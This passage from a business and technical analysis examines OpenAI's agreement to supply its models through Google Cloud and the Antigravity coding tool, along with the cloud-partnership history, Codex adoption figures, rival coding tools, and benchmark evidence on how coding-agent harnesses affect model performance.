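But OpenAI already had access to big companies. It said in late September that 2.5 million businesses used its products, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Many Google Cloud customers are presumably among them, and the agreement may change who bills those customers more than how much they buy. Fried also points out that OpenAI still has to persuade companies to choose its models over others on the same cloud.

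### From Microsoft's exclusive rights to Google Cloud

OpenAI was a Google Cloud customer more than a year before Google Cloud sold OpenAI's frontier models. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The two companies dropped that restriction in January 2025. OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft was supplying, and in May 2025 it finalized a deal to rent some from Google, according to IT Brew's *To meet massive compute demands, OpenAI calls on Google Cloud*. OpenAI would use Google's machines for ChatGPT and its API in the US, the UK, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI to move to Google Cloud infrastructure to boost ChatGPT computing power*.

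Google was only supplying computing power, though. Microsoft still had the exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models on its cloud, so Google Cloud customers couldn't buy them from Google.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI strained that arrangement. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract to use Amazon's computing in November 2025, and in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion. According to index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*, the investment came with conditions about hosting some OpenAI technology exclusively on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft disputed that exclusivity, and by March it was reportedly considering legal action.

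The two companies settled on new terms on 27 April, which Microsoft (2026) published. OpenAI can now offer all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive. Microsoft kept a good deal:

- It remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner. OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft can't support what they need and chooses not to.
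- Its license to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032.
- It receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, at the same percentage as before but up to a total cap.
- It is still a major shareholder.

Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). This gives OpenAI another reason to want sales elsewhere. OpenAI apparently gets nothing when Microsoft resells Astra on Azure, but it presumably gets most of the price when Google sells it. OpenAI may owe Microsoft part of what it earns through Google, since the published terms don't exempt sales on other clouds. But if OpenAI is going to reach the cap on those payments anyway, selling through Google only means paying Microsoft sooner.

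OpenAI's latest models and Codex were available through Amazon the next day, according to Sophia's *OpenAI brings latest AI models, Codex coding agent to Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Oracle followed in June. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and AWS made it generally available on 8 September, so Azure's right to go first gave it a lead of at most five days. Google Cloud's preview came nearly seven weeks after the release.

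The Google agreement is better evidence than the Amazon deal that OpenAI wants the sales themselves. The Amazon deal came with a huge investment, which gave OpenAI reasons to sign beyond reaching more customers, whereas Google has no known stake in OpenAI.

### What selling through Amazon has brought in

OpenAI has sold models through Amazon since April, which should be a good test of the argument, but neither company had quantified the extra business when Fried wrote about it in October.

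Amazon's results eight days later added little evidence that OpenAI gains. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that token use on Bedrock grew nearly 17-fold in a year and that spending by Fortune 500 customers grew nearly sevenfold. But Bedrock sells many companies' models, and OpenAI's latest ones had been there for only about five months of that year. AI Brief (2026), a news digest, reports that the drug maker Amgen and the design-software company Autodesk are evaluating OpenAI's models through Amazon, which doesn't yet amount to a sale.

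OpenAI's business revenue grew faster over the summer. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), citing CNBC, reported in August that OpenAI's annualized business revenue had grown about 50% since the quarter began, compared with 35% for the whole company. OpenAI had also just released GPT-5.6, and its coding products were growing very fast, so it's hard to say how much Amazon contributed.

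Even if the Amazon sales are large, they might not give OpenAI much of an edge. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that most customers will use several models, and that within two or three years six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of the work. Jassy has an interest in saying this because Amazon sells access to many models, but if he's right, OpenAI has to be on every cloud just to keep up. The analyst Mike Leone told Fried that once every cloud has the top models, the advantage goes to whoever best handles a company's data, governance and costs. Google and Amazon are well placed to do that.

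### How big Codex is

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, over six times as many as when the desktop app came out in February. About 20% of them were knowledge workers, and developers were still the largest group. The 5 million figure seems to be the last clear count for Codex alone.

In July OpenAI began counting Codex together with ChatGPT Work, its agent for research, documents and other office tasks. The combined total was 10 million that month and about 20 million in August. It passed 35 million in late September and 40 million by mid-October, according to IT之家 and 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

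Far fewer than 40 million people may be using Codex to program. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) criticized OpenAI in July for not explaining what it counted as an active user. Nobody outside the company could tell how many of those counted were ChatGPT users trying one of these features for the first time. OpenAI was also resetting usage allowances at each milestone and had temporarily lifted the five-hour limits on several paid plans.

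Antigravity had roughly 2.4 million weekly users in July, about half of Codex's total in June. That older Codex figure is probably the fairest one to compare with Antigravity's.

There seems to be no public figure for Codex's revenue. The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* credited Codex with boosting OpenAI's revenue. 虎嗅网 puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion and says annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by the end of July. It also says no public data shows how many Codex users become big business customers.

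### Why supply a competitor?

Many Antigravity users may not be choosing between Antigravity and Codex, perhaps because their employer's Gemini Enterprise subscription includes Antigravity or because they like it. The frontier models they can pick from are Gemini and Claude, so OpenAI earns nothing from their work there. If Antigravity offered Astra, OpenAI could win some of that work without persuading anyone to change tools.

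But some people who now pay OpenAI directly would move to Antigravity too, and Google presumably keeps part of each sale. Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, which means OpenAI keeps about 33 cents of each dollar of direct sales after the cost of delivering its products. Suppose Google took 20 cents of each dollar (an invented figure) and the computing cost OpenAI the same either way. OpenAI would keep 13 cents of each dollar from a new customer and lose 20 cents on each dollar that moved over from a direct purchase. New customers would have to provide about 60% of the sales through Antigravity for OpenAI to gain. If Google took only 5 cents, about 15% would be enough.

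OpenAI probably needs fewer new customers than that to break even. The 33% margin covers the whole company, including ChatGPT's many free users, so the margin on business customers is likely higher.

The weaker hold on the developer worries me-too suppliers in any market, but it could be especially costly here because switching is so easy.

OpenAI sets the default model in Codex, and a developer who wants Claude usually has to open another tool. In Antigravity, Astra would be one entry in a menu, and the developer could switch to Gemini before her next request. OpenAI might therefore attract developers while Astra is ahead but lose them as soon as another company releases a better model.

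OpenAI would also have less chance to sell her anything else. According to 机器之心, the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app in July. A programmer who opens it to fix the voucher bug finds ChatGPT Work in the same program and might start using it for reports and spreadsheets, but she wouldn't come across it in Antigravity.

When a developer uses Codex, OpenAI's software can record which edits she rejects and how often she has to step in, as far as her settings and contract allow. In Antigravity, Google's software could record this feedback instead. Neither company has said what usage information OpenAI would receive.

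Appearing in Antigravity looks good for OpenAI while Antigravity is much smaller than Codex, because most of the coding work OpenAI could win there would be new to it. The arrangement would look worse if Antigravity became the standard tool at large companies, because OpenAI would then depend on Google to decide how quickly new OpenAI models appeared, what limits they had and which model users saw first.

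### Selling Codex through Google Cloud as a hedge

OpenAI has partly protected itself by bringing Codex to Google Cloud as well. Because Codex can run on the OpenAI models there, a company can spend its Google commitment on them without changing tools. If it could do so only inside Antigravity, a company with money left on its commitment would have a reason to move its programmers off Codex, even if they preferred it. Codex also has a head start, since preview customers could connect it from the first day.

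This doesn't remove the risk. Google presumably takes a share of those Codex sales too. Some companies will already have Antigravity through Gemini Enterprise, while someone has to set up Codex to work with Google Cloud. The hedge also doesn't help OpenAI keep individual subscribers, who have no cloud commitment to spend.

### How to tell whether Antigravity takes users or adds them

Once OpenAI's models reach Antigravity, a few measurements would help to separate the two outcomes:

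| Measurement | Antigravity takes users from Codex | Antigravity adds customers |
|---|---|---|
| Codex use at companies that turn on OpenAI's models in Antigravity | Falls | Holds steady or grows |
| Those companies' total spending on OpenAI's models, including direct purchases | Stays about the same | Rises |
| What people who choose Astra in Antigravity used before | Mostly Codex | Mostly Gemini, Claude or no coding agent |

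The second row is probably the most useful, because a company could use Codex a little less and still spend far more on OpenAI's models overall. OpenAI's combined user count would be little help, because it could keep rising as office workers take up ChatGPT Work, even while programmers leave Codex.

If OpenAI released a new model in the same month as the Antigravity launch, use of both Codex and Antigravity could rise, hiding any switching between them. A better test would compare companies that get the models in Antigravity early with similar companies that get them later. Google and OpenAI would each have only part of the data, and neither has much reason to publish it. Outsiders could learn something by surveying the same developers before and after the launch about which tool and model they used for most of their work.

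## The case that little changes, because other coding tools already offer several companies' models

In late November 2026, developers could use GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in Zed, a code editor, without waiting for Google. A sceptic would say that Antigravity is catching up with tools like this, and that anyone who cares about choosing between models is probably using such a tool already.

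Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's GitHub, offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before Antigravity launched. GitHub lists OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash among the models it retired from Copilot on 23 October 2025, almost four weeks before that launch.

### The menus in autumn 2026

Copilot also gets new OpenAI models quickly. GitHub (2026) began adding GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, a day after OpenAI released it, for subscribers on four of its plans. They could select it in Visual Studio Code, the JetBrains editors, Xcode and the command-line program, among other places. Copilot turns on new models for companies unless an administrator has blocked them, but an administrator has to turn on the Claude models in Gemini Enterprise.

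The table compares each company's main models. The evidence for Copilot is older than the rest, so Copilot may have since added newer Claude and Gemini models.

| Tool | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | GPT-6 Astra (September) | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 (April) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash (July) |
| Cursor (23 November) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon, 3.8 Flash |
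| Zed (21 November) | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon, 3.5 Flash |
| Antigravity (November) | No frontier model yet | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |

Cursor is a code editor with its own agent. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* also lists models from Meta and from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but no GPT-6 model. OpenAI decided in August not to supply Cursor with new models.

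Some plans for these tools don't include every model. According to Cursor's *Available models*, the Free and Plus plans include only Cursor's own models. Zed leaves Astra and Claude Opus out of its student plan, and its Pro trial includes only GPT-6 Luna. The same model can also have different limits in different tools. GPT-5.6 Sol accepts up to a million tokens at once in Cursor but only 272,000 tokens of input in Zed, so a developer with a large codebase could fit more of it into one call in Cursor.

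Companies also remove models from their coding tools. In May, GitHub's *Updates to available models in Copilot on web* (2026) announced that Copilot's chat on the GitHub website would drop every Gemini model to make responses more reliable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed. The same month, Zed retired its last hosted models from xAI, the maker of Grok. Google is unlikely to drop Gemini from Antigravity, so a developer who wants Gemini alongside other models is probably safer there than in a tool whose maker could decide Gemini isn't worth supporting.

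### Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI and Anthropic built Codex and Claude Code for their own models. When OpenAI retired two GPT-5.4 models from Codex for people signed in with ChatGPT, it recommended two GPT-5.6 models in their place in its release notes, *Белешке о издању* (2026). A technical user can change either tool's settings to use another company's model, but that takes more work than picking one from a menu.

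Developers can also run several of these agents side by side. GitHub's Agent HQ brings coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cognition and xAI into GitHub and Visual Studio Code, according to *Cursor introduces a new model built for agents*. The developer with the voucher bug could ask OpenAI's agent to fix it and, if she didn't like the fix, try Anthropic's without leaving her editor.

Using a separate agent for each model supports the sceptic's case, because each model runs in the harness its maker designed for it, while Astra in Antigravity would have to work with Google's. But the second agent might have to repeat the first one's searches and tests, and the developer would have to manage permissions and bills for both.

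### Has more choice won developers over?

The available figures don't show tools with several companies' models pulling ahead, as they should be if developers cared a lot about having that choice. Claude Code and Codex have both grown very large, and Codex had about twice Antigravity's weekly users in mid-2026, even though Antigravity offered Claude as well as Gemini.

Cursor has done well too. SpaceX paid $60 billion for it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*. Amplifying's profile of Cursor reports the company's claim that it serves 60% of the Fortune 500, though a company where one team uses Cursor could count the same as one where everybody does.

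The same profile suggests that Cursor's managers worried about Claude Code, a tool built around one company's models, even though Cursor offered a long menu of models. At one point Cursor reportedly accounted for 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Then Anthropic launched Claude Code, and the tool's success led Cursor to start an internal push in January 2026 to build more of its own models.

Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said in August that OpenAI's models made up about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to Business Today (2026). Truell had a reason to play down their importance, because OpenAI had just announced that it would withdraw them, and it isn't clear how Cursor measured traffic. But if the figure is roughly right, Cursor's users rarely chose OpenAI's models even though the tool offered them. People who prefer those models may use Codex instead. Adding Astra to Antigravity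 could have a similarly small effect.

Spending data can't settle the question either. The Ramp card data that 凤凰网 cites covers far more than coding. It also presumably records which vendor a company paid, not which model its staff used, so a Cursor subscription would count as spending on Cursor even if the developers used Claude all day.

These figures show that a coding tool can grow very large without offering rivals' models, which is a reason to doubt that Antigravity's longer list of models will bring in many new users. They can't give market shares, because none of them comes from asking a representative sample of developers which tool they use most.

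### What would still be new about Antigravity

One reply to the sceptic is that Google, unlike Zed, makes frontier models itself. Zed has little to lose when a customer picks Astra over Gemini, but Google would be offering its two main rivals' models alongside its own in Antigravity.

It is unusual for a company that develops its own models to offer competitors' models in its coding tool, but Google isn't the only one that does. SpaceX owns xAI, and Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that it had become part of SpaceX. Cursor now offers Grok 4.7, which it trained with SpaceX's AI division, alongside Claude and Gemini. Google has offered Claude in Antigravity since launch, so the change is that OpenAI has agreed to supply its frontier models too.

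The other reply is that Google Cloud customers can pay for OpenAI's models from their existing spending commitments, as Fried notes. If the online shop's developers use Claude or Gemini in Cursor on an individual plan, they have to buy prepaid credit from Cursor, which is a new expense. If Google lets customers use their commitments for Astra in Antigravity, the shop could pay from a budget it already has.

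That would be a real benefit, but the shop may not need Antigravity to get it, since preview customers can already use Codex through Google Cloud. The contract argument is therefore a better reason to think the wider agreement will matter than to think adding OpenAI's models to Antigravity will matter much.

The sceptic seems mostly right about individual developers, who can already get all three companies' models in other tools and usually have no cloud spending commitment to use up. The argument that little changes is weaker for companies that have committed money to Google Cloud, especially if they have approved Antigravity but not Cursor or Zed.

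### If every cloud has the top models

The analyst Mike Leone predicts that cloud providers with the same top models will compete on data, governance and costs, which partly supports the case that little changes. If he is right, offering more models won't give Google much of an edge, but the agreement could still matter because it lets Google compete on its other strengths.

Governance here means the rules about who may use a model, what it may see and who keeps a record. Coding tools already differ on this:

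- **Where the data goes.** In Cursor, companies can keep their requests to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the US, but not those to Gemini 4 Argon.
- **Which model did the work.** Cursor's business plans include a router that picks a model for each request. It hides the model's name by default, though an administrator can display it. A company that has to record which model wrote each change would need to turn that on.
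- **Which models a company can ban.** An administrator who blocks Grok 4.6 in Cursor disables the router, because Cursor requires Grok 4.6 as one of its options.

A cloud provider could win customers by handling things like data location and logging better. Google might, for example, let a bank keep all its model requests in one country and see them in one log.

But the model's maker sets some of the rules, wherever the customer buys the model. Zed warns that Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its Claude Fable models for at least 30 days for safety purposes, and Cursor requires business customers to approve this before they use Fable. For Copilot, GitHub says its agreement that Anthropic won't retain data doesn't cover some of Anthropic's test features. A better cloud service can make these rules easier to manage but can't necessarily remove them.

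Not every cloud has the top models yet, and new versions reach different clouds at different times. If one cloud got a much better model two months before the others, some customers would probably care more about getting it early than about governance.

Leone was also talking about clouds, not coding tools. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that coding tools increasingly compete as combinations of a model and a harness. If so, two tools offering the same models could still differ a lot in how well they fix the voucher bug. IDC names Antigravity among the tools that have to decide how closely to tie the model and harness together, and says no approach has clearly won yet.

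### When suppliers are also competitors

A tool that offers several companies' models depends on those companies continuing to supply them. In June 2025 Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool, because it didn't want to supply a product that its main rival, OpenAI, was trying to buy.

OpenAI's purchase fell through the next month. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of its staff. They went on to work on Antigravity, so its team includes people who have experienced this risk. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company, and Windsurf regained full access to Claude.

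Similarly, on 28 August 2026, two weeks after Cursor announced that SpaceX had acquired it, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company would end its contract to supply Cursor with models. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cutoff date and said it wouldn't provide new models in the meantime. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

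OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms. It pointed out that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke them. IDC explains that xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's outputs, a practice called distillation. Coding tools produce a lot of useful material for distillation because they record how a model searches, edits and debugs. Nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

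IDC also points out that the decision helps Codex by weakening a leading alternative. That may have been part of the motive, but it can't be the whole explanation, because less than eight weeks later OpenAI agreed to supply Antigravity, which also competes with Codex and belongs to a company with its own frontier models. OpenAI seems willing to supply a competitor if it trusts the contract and gets enough in return. Google's promise not to train foundation models on data from the OpenAI service probably helped.

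Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it planned to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a news report carried by Euronext. IDC suggests that this is partly because Anthropic wants access to SpaceX's computing power. If so, a supplier's decision can depend on business unrelated to the coding tool.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI's models left Cursor on 12 November. Before then, OpenAI had told users that the two companies still had to confirm the date. Cursor's price list still included GPT-5.6 on 23 November, but it didn't include Claude Fable 5.2, which Google Cloud had been selling for two weeks, so the list may have been out of date. Either way, Cursor users can connect their own OpenAI account for some features or run Codex as an extension inside Cursor.

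Cursor has also protected itself by building its own models. Its Composer 2.5 came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent coding tests, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It came first on Cursor's own test, which is weaker evidence.

Google is in a safer position than Cursor was, because it already has Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI, which supply it with models, also have reason to stay on good terms with it, since both rent computing from it. But this mostly protects Google. A developer who chose Antigravity for Astra would still lose access to it there if OpenAI withdrew it, and the companies haven't said how much notice customers would get. A company that adopts Antigravity mainly for OpenAI's models should probably keep Codex set up as well.

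## Whether a model works as well in another company's tool

OpenAI can design Codex around its own models and train those models to work in Codex. Google can adapt Antigravity to GPT-6 Astra but can't retrain the model. If Astra works much worse in Antigravity as a result, developers who want it have reason to stay in Codex. If the difference is small, they can choose between the tools based on price, convenience and administration.

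Most experiments suggest that changing the tool makes little difference to how well a strong model works, though a few found large differences that are hard to predict. None of them tested a GPT-6 model in Antigravity.

### How an edit can fail

A model has to write each edit in a format that the harness can process. One harness may require a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, with a few unchanged lines around them. Another may require the exact passage to replace, followed by its replacement. A third may offer only a command line and let the model edit files by any method the command line allows. A model will probably make fewer mistakes in the format it used most in training.

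Suppose Astra was trained mainly on patches, while Antigravity requires the exact old text and the new text. This example is invented, and neither company has described how OpenAI's models will edit files in Antigravity. Astra finds the line in the shop's code that divides by zero and requests an edit, but it writes the old line with four spaces at the start when the file has eight. Antigravity finds no match for that text and returns an error. Astra reads the file again, copies the line correctly and resends the edit. The shop gets the same fix after two extra model calls.

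A weaker model might resend the same faulty edit several times, or rewrite the whole file and lose other parts of it. If the passage appears twice and the software changes the wrong copy, the result could be worse, because the model gets no error message. The shop would then depend on its tests or the developer to catch the mistake.

Edit formats seem to matter for some models. A blog post by qepo17 (2026), *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, attributes far fewer failed edits to Hashline, a format that changes how a model refers to lines of code. But strong models can often work around unfamiliar tools. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and tested Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard bug-fixing tasks. The number it solved stayed within one of its usual 35 or 36, presumably because it edited files through the command line.

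Models specialised for one harness may work less well in another. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on one harness's sessions lost up to 29 points in a different harness, while the original models varied far less. It isn't clear how closely GPT-6 models resemble the fine-tuned models.

### Instructions, memory and permissions

Coding tools send standing instructions and tool descriptions with every model call. Liu and Han measured these at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode (another coding agent) and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness from Princeton. A company can adjust its instructions to its own model's habits. For example, a company whose model asks too many questions might instruct it to keep working, and another company's model given the same instructions might then keep going when it should have asked.

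Longer instructions don't seem to help much on average, though. Claude Code sends about twenty times as much instruction text as mini-SWE-agent, but Liu and Han found that their success rates differed by only 0.2 points, averaged across four models and more than 400 tasks.

The harness also controls what gets dropped or summarized when a session grows too long for the model. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested this on 169 bug-fixing tasks with a limit of 20,480 tokens at a time. With the same model, a harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. Current coding tools give models many times more room, so this problem would rarely affect a quick fix like the voucher bug, but it could affect a long session.

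Antigravity could differ a lot from Codex here. If its background Gemini models summarize sessions for OpenAI's models as they do for Claude, Astra would continue a long session from a summary that Gemini wrote. If the summary left out that the receipt page needs the number from the checkout code, Astra could break the receipts again.

A model's reasoning can get lost in a similar way. Many models write out their reasoning before they request a tool, and the harness may or may not send that reasoning back with the next call. Without it, Astra would have a record of reading the receipt code but not of why it had rejected its first fix. Liu and Han report that Claude Code keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, but they didn't test the effect of keeping it. They did test a small Qwen model with reasoning turned off altogether. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose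 by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses.

Caching mostly affects speed and cost. The cloud service can store the part of the conversation it has already processed and reuse it in the next round. This only works if the beginning of the conversation stays the same, so a harness that keeps rewriting old messages loses the benefit. Another company's harness can still use the cache well. Arjmandi (2026) found in *Harness or Model?* that 87 to 98% of input came from the cache in every combination of model and harness, including those with a neutral harness.

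The effect of permissions is harder to judge from experiments because researchers usually turn permission checks off. Arjmandi disabled the harnesses' own approval and sandbox systems, and GitHub allowed every tool when it tested Copilot. If the shop's administrator followed Google Cloud's advice to use stricter settings with other companies' models, Astra might have to wait for the developer's approval before each test run, or work in a sandbox where some tests don't run. She couldn't then leave it to work alone for an hour, even if its code was just as good.

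### The same model in different harnesses

The most direct public comparison uses Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The Terminal-Bench team ran several models both in their makers' harnesses and in its own neutral harness, Terminus 2.

| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | Maker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% ±2.2 (Codex) | 78.2% ±2.4 | 5.2 points |
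| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% ±2.0 (Claude Code) | 80.4% ±2.3 | 2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% ±2.5 (Claude Code) | 74.6% ±2.4 | 4.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% ±2.9 (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% ±2.9 | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% ±2.7 (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% ±2.6 | −8.1 points |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tools raised their models' scores by roughly 3 to 5 points, which is not much more than the margins of error. Google's tool, Gemini CLI, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score, so a company's own tool isn't always the best one for its model. This doesn't show that Antigravity would do badly, because it is a different tool from Gemini CLI.

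Some older GPT models lost far more. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-5.4 at 77.3% in Codex and 54.8% in Terminus 2. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. The big loss probably came from a poor match with Terminus 2 in particular, because GitHub ran GPT-5.4 in Copilot's command-line tool and found only a small difference from Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

GPT-6 Astra's available scores are almost identical in two different harnesses. Snorkel AI lists it at 87.4% ±1.8 in Codex, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists it at 87.3% in Terminus 2. However, the two testers' results may not be comparable. Vals AI, which tests models independently, scored GPT-5.5 in Codex at only 57.3%, 26 points below the Terminal-Bench team's result for the same model, harness and tasks. Given that gap, Astra's matching scores could be a coincidence rather than a sign that it would work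 as well in Antigravity.

Arjmandi's experiment avoids that problem by running everything on one system. It compared GPT-5.5's results on 80 tasks in Codex and in deepagents, a harness that works with many companies' models. Most tasks came from private codebases, and the rest were contest problems published after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers. With two attempts per task in each harness, GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in Codex and 54.4% in deepagents. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 4.4 points in favor of deepagents to 6.9 points in favor of Codex.

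This is probably the best single piece of evidence on GPT models outside Codex, but it can't rule out a moderate advantage for either harness. Arjmandi works for a company with its own platform for running several harnesses, so the company has some interest in the result.

The average can hide differences between kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.8 did about equally well overall in Anthropic's harness and deepagents, but in Anthropic's harness it scored 9 points lower on repository tasks and 24 points higher on contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. GPT-5.5 showed no similar pattern, but it was slower outside Codex. A typical completed run took 280 seconds in Codex and 420 in deepagents, so a developer who switched tools might notice the wait before any difference in the code.

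Copilot is a closer comparison to Antigravity than deepagents is, because it's a large company's commercial tool that offers many models. GitHub compared it with Codex and Claude Code on five benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did somewhat worse in Copilot on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, and somewhat better on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. GitHub concluded that the differences were within normal variation between runs. Its results agree with Arjmandi's but are weaker evidence, because GitHub sells Copilot and reported the best of five runs instead of the average on the smaller benchmarks.

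### How much of the difference is chance?

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed. Many comparisons don't account for this, so small differences between harnesses look more meaningful than they are.

Liu and Han tested this directly by running seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeating many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching harness also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode, so it did no better in its maker's harness, Claude Code, on these tasks. None of the seven models came from OpenAI or Google, so the study is less direct evidence about Astra than Arjmandi's.

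The study did find a few real harness effects. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. A developer using Astra in Antigravity could run into a fault like the one with Qwen, but Google could probably fix it with an update.

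Other studies also found that the best harness depends on the model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific work, and neither harness was consistently better. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses running the same model, and only the largest was clearly too large to be chance. Vaughan (2026) reports that the security company Endor Labs ranked GPT-5.5 first for code security in Cursor but joint third in Codex.

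qepo17 goes much further, arguing that the harness matters more than the model because Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58% to 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 depending on the harness. But 28 of that version's 89 tasks had faults. After the benchmark team fixed them, the model's score in Claude Code rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, according to Snorkel AI. Scores in other harnesses may have risen too, but the original 58% wasn't a fair measure of what Claude Code could do.

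Comparisons that also vary the model usually find that the model matters more than the harness. Liu and Han cite the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, where five harnesses running one model differed by 4.9 points and twelve models in one harness differed by 16.8. Most of those results came from single runs, but the gap between the two figures is large.

### What can anyone say about Antigravity?

There appears to be no public test of a GPT-6 model in Antigravity, as expected before Google adds the models. Antigravity is also missing from the main leaderboards, so outsiders have no good baseline even for Gemini in Google's own tool. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, for example, tested the GPT-6 models only in Codex, the Claude models in Claude Code and the Gemini models in mini-SWE-agent.

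Most of the evidence is consistent with Astra scoring 0 to 5 points lower in Antigravity than in Codex. The loss could be much larger if Google connects the model badly. Liu and Han describe a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a basic connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Early complaints about Astra in Antigravity might therefore reflect faults in the first version more than any lasting disadvantage.

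A fair test would run the same version of Astra, at the same reasoning setting, on the same tasks more than once in both Codex and Antigravity. Liu and Han calculate that about 445 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point difference four times out of five, while a test with 45 tasks would miss even a 13-point difference about half the time. If the online shop tried fixing ten bugs in each tool, it would learn whether edits fail or approval requests get in the way, but not much about which tool solves more bugs.

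### How current models compare on coding

Cognition, Devin's maker, published *FrontierCode 2.0* on 27 October 2026. The benchmark measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's changes, so passing tests isn't enough. A solution gets no points if it fails an essential requirement, and otherwise gets a weighted score for correctness and design. For example, a fix to a shop's voucher system that broke the receipt page would probably score zero, while one that worked but ignored the shop's coding style might lose a few points.

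Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. Cognition has a commercial interest because it sells its own coding model, SWE-2, but that model scored only 23.9%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic was reporting on its own model, but the score is plausible given Opus 5.5's result.

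Gemini's position changes a lot from test to test:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | 42.8% | 26.3% (4 Argon) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 64.8% ±3.1 | 58.2% ±2.8 | 19.1% ±3.4 (3.8 Flash) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, run by Vals AI | 87.6% | 87.3% | 57.7% (4 Argon) |
| FrontierCS 2 | 28 of 48 tasks | 22 of 48 tasks | 26 of 48 tasks (4 Argon) |

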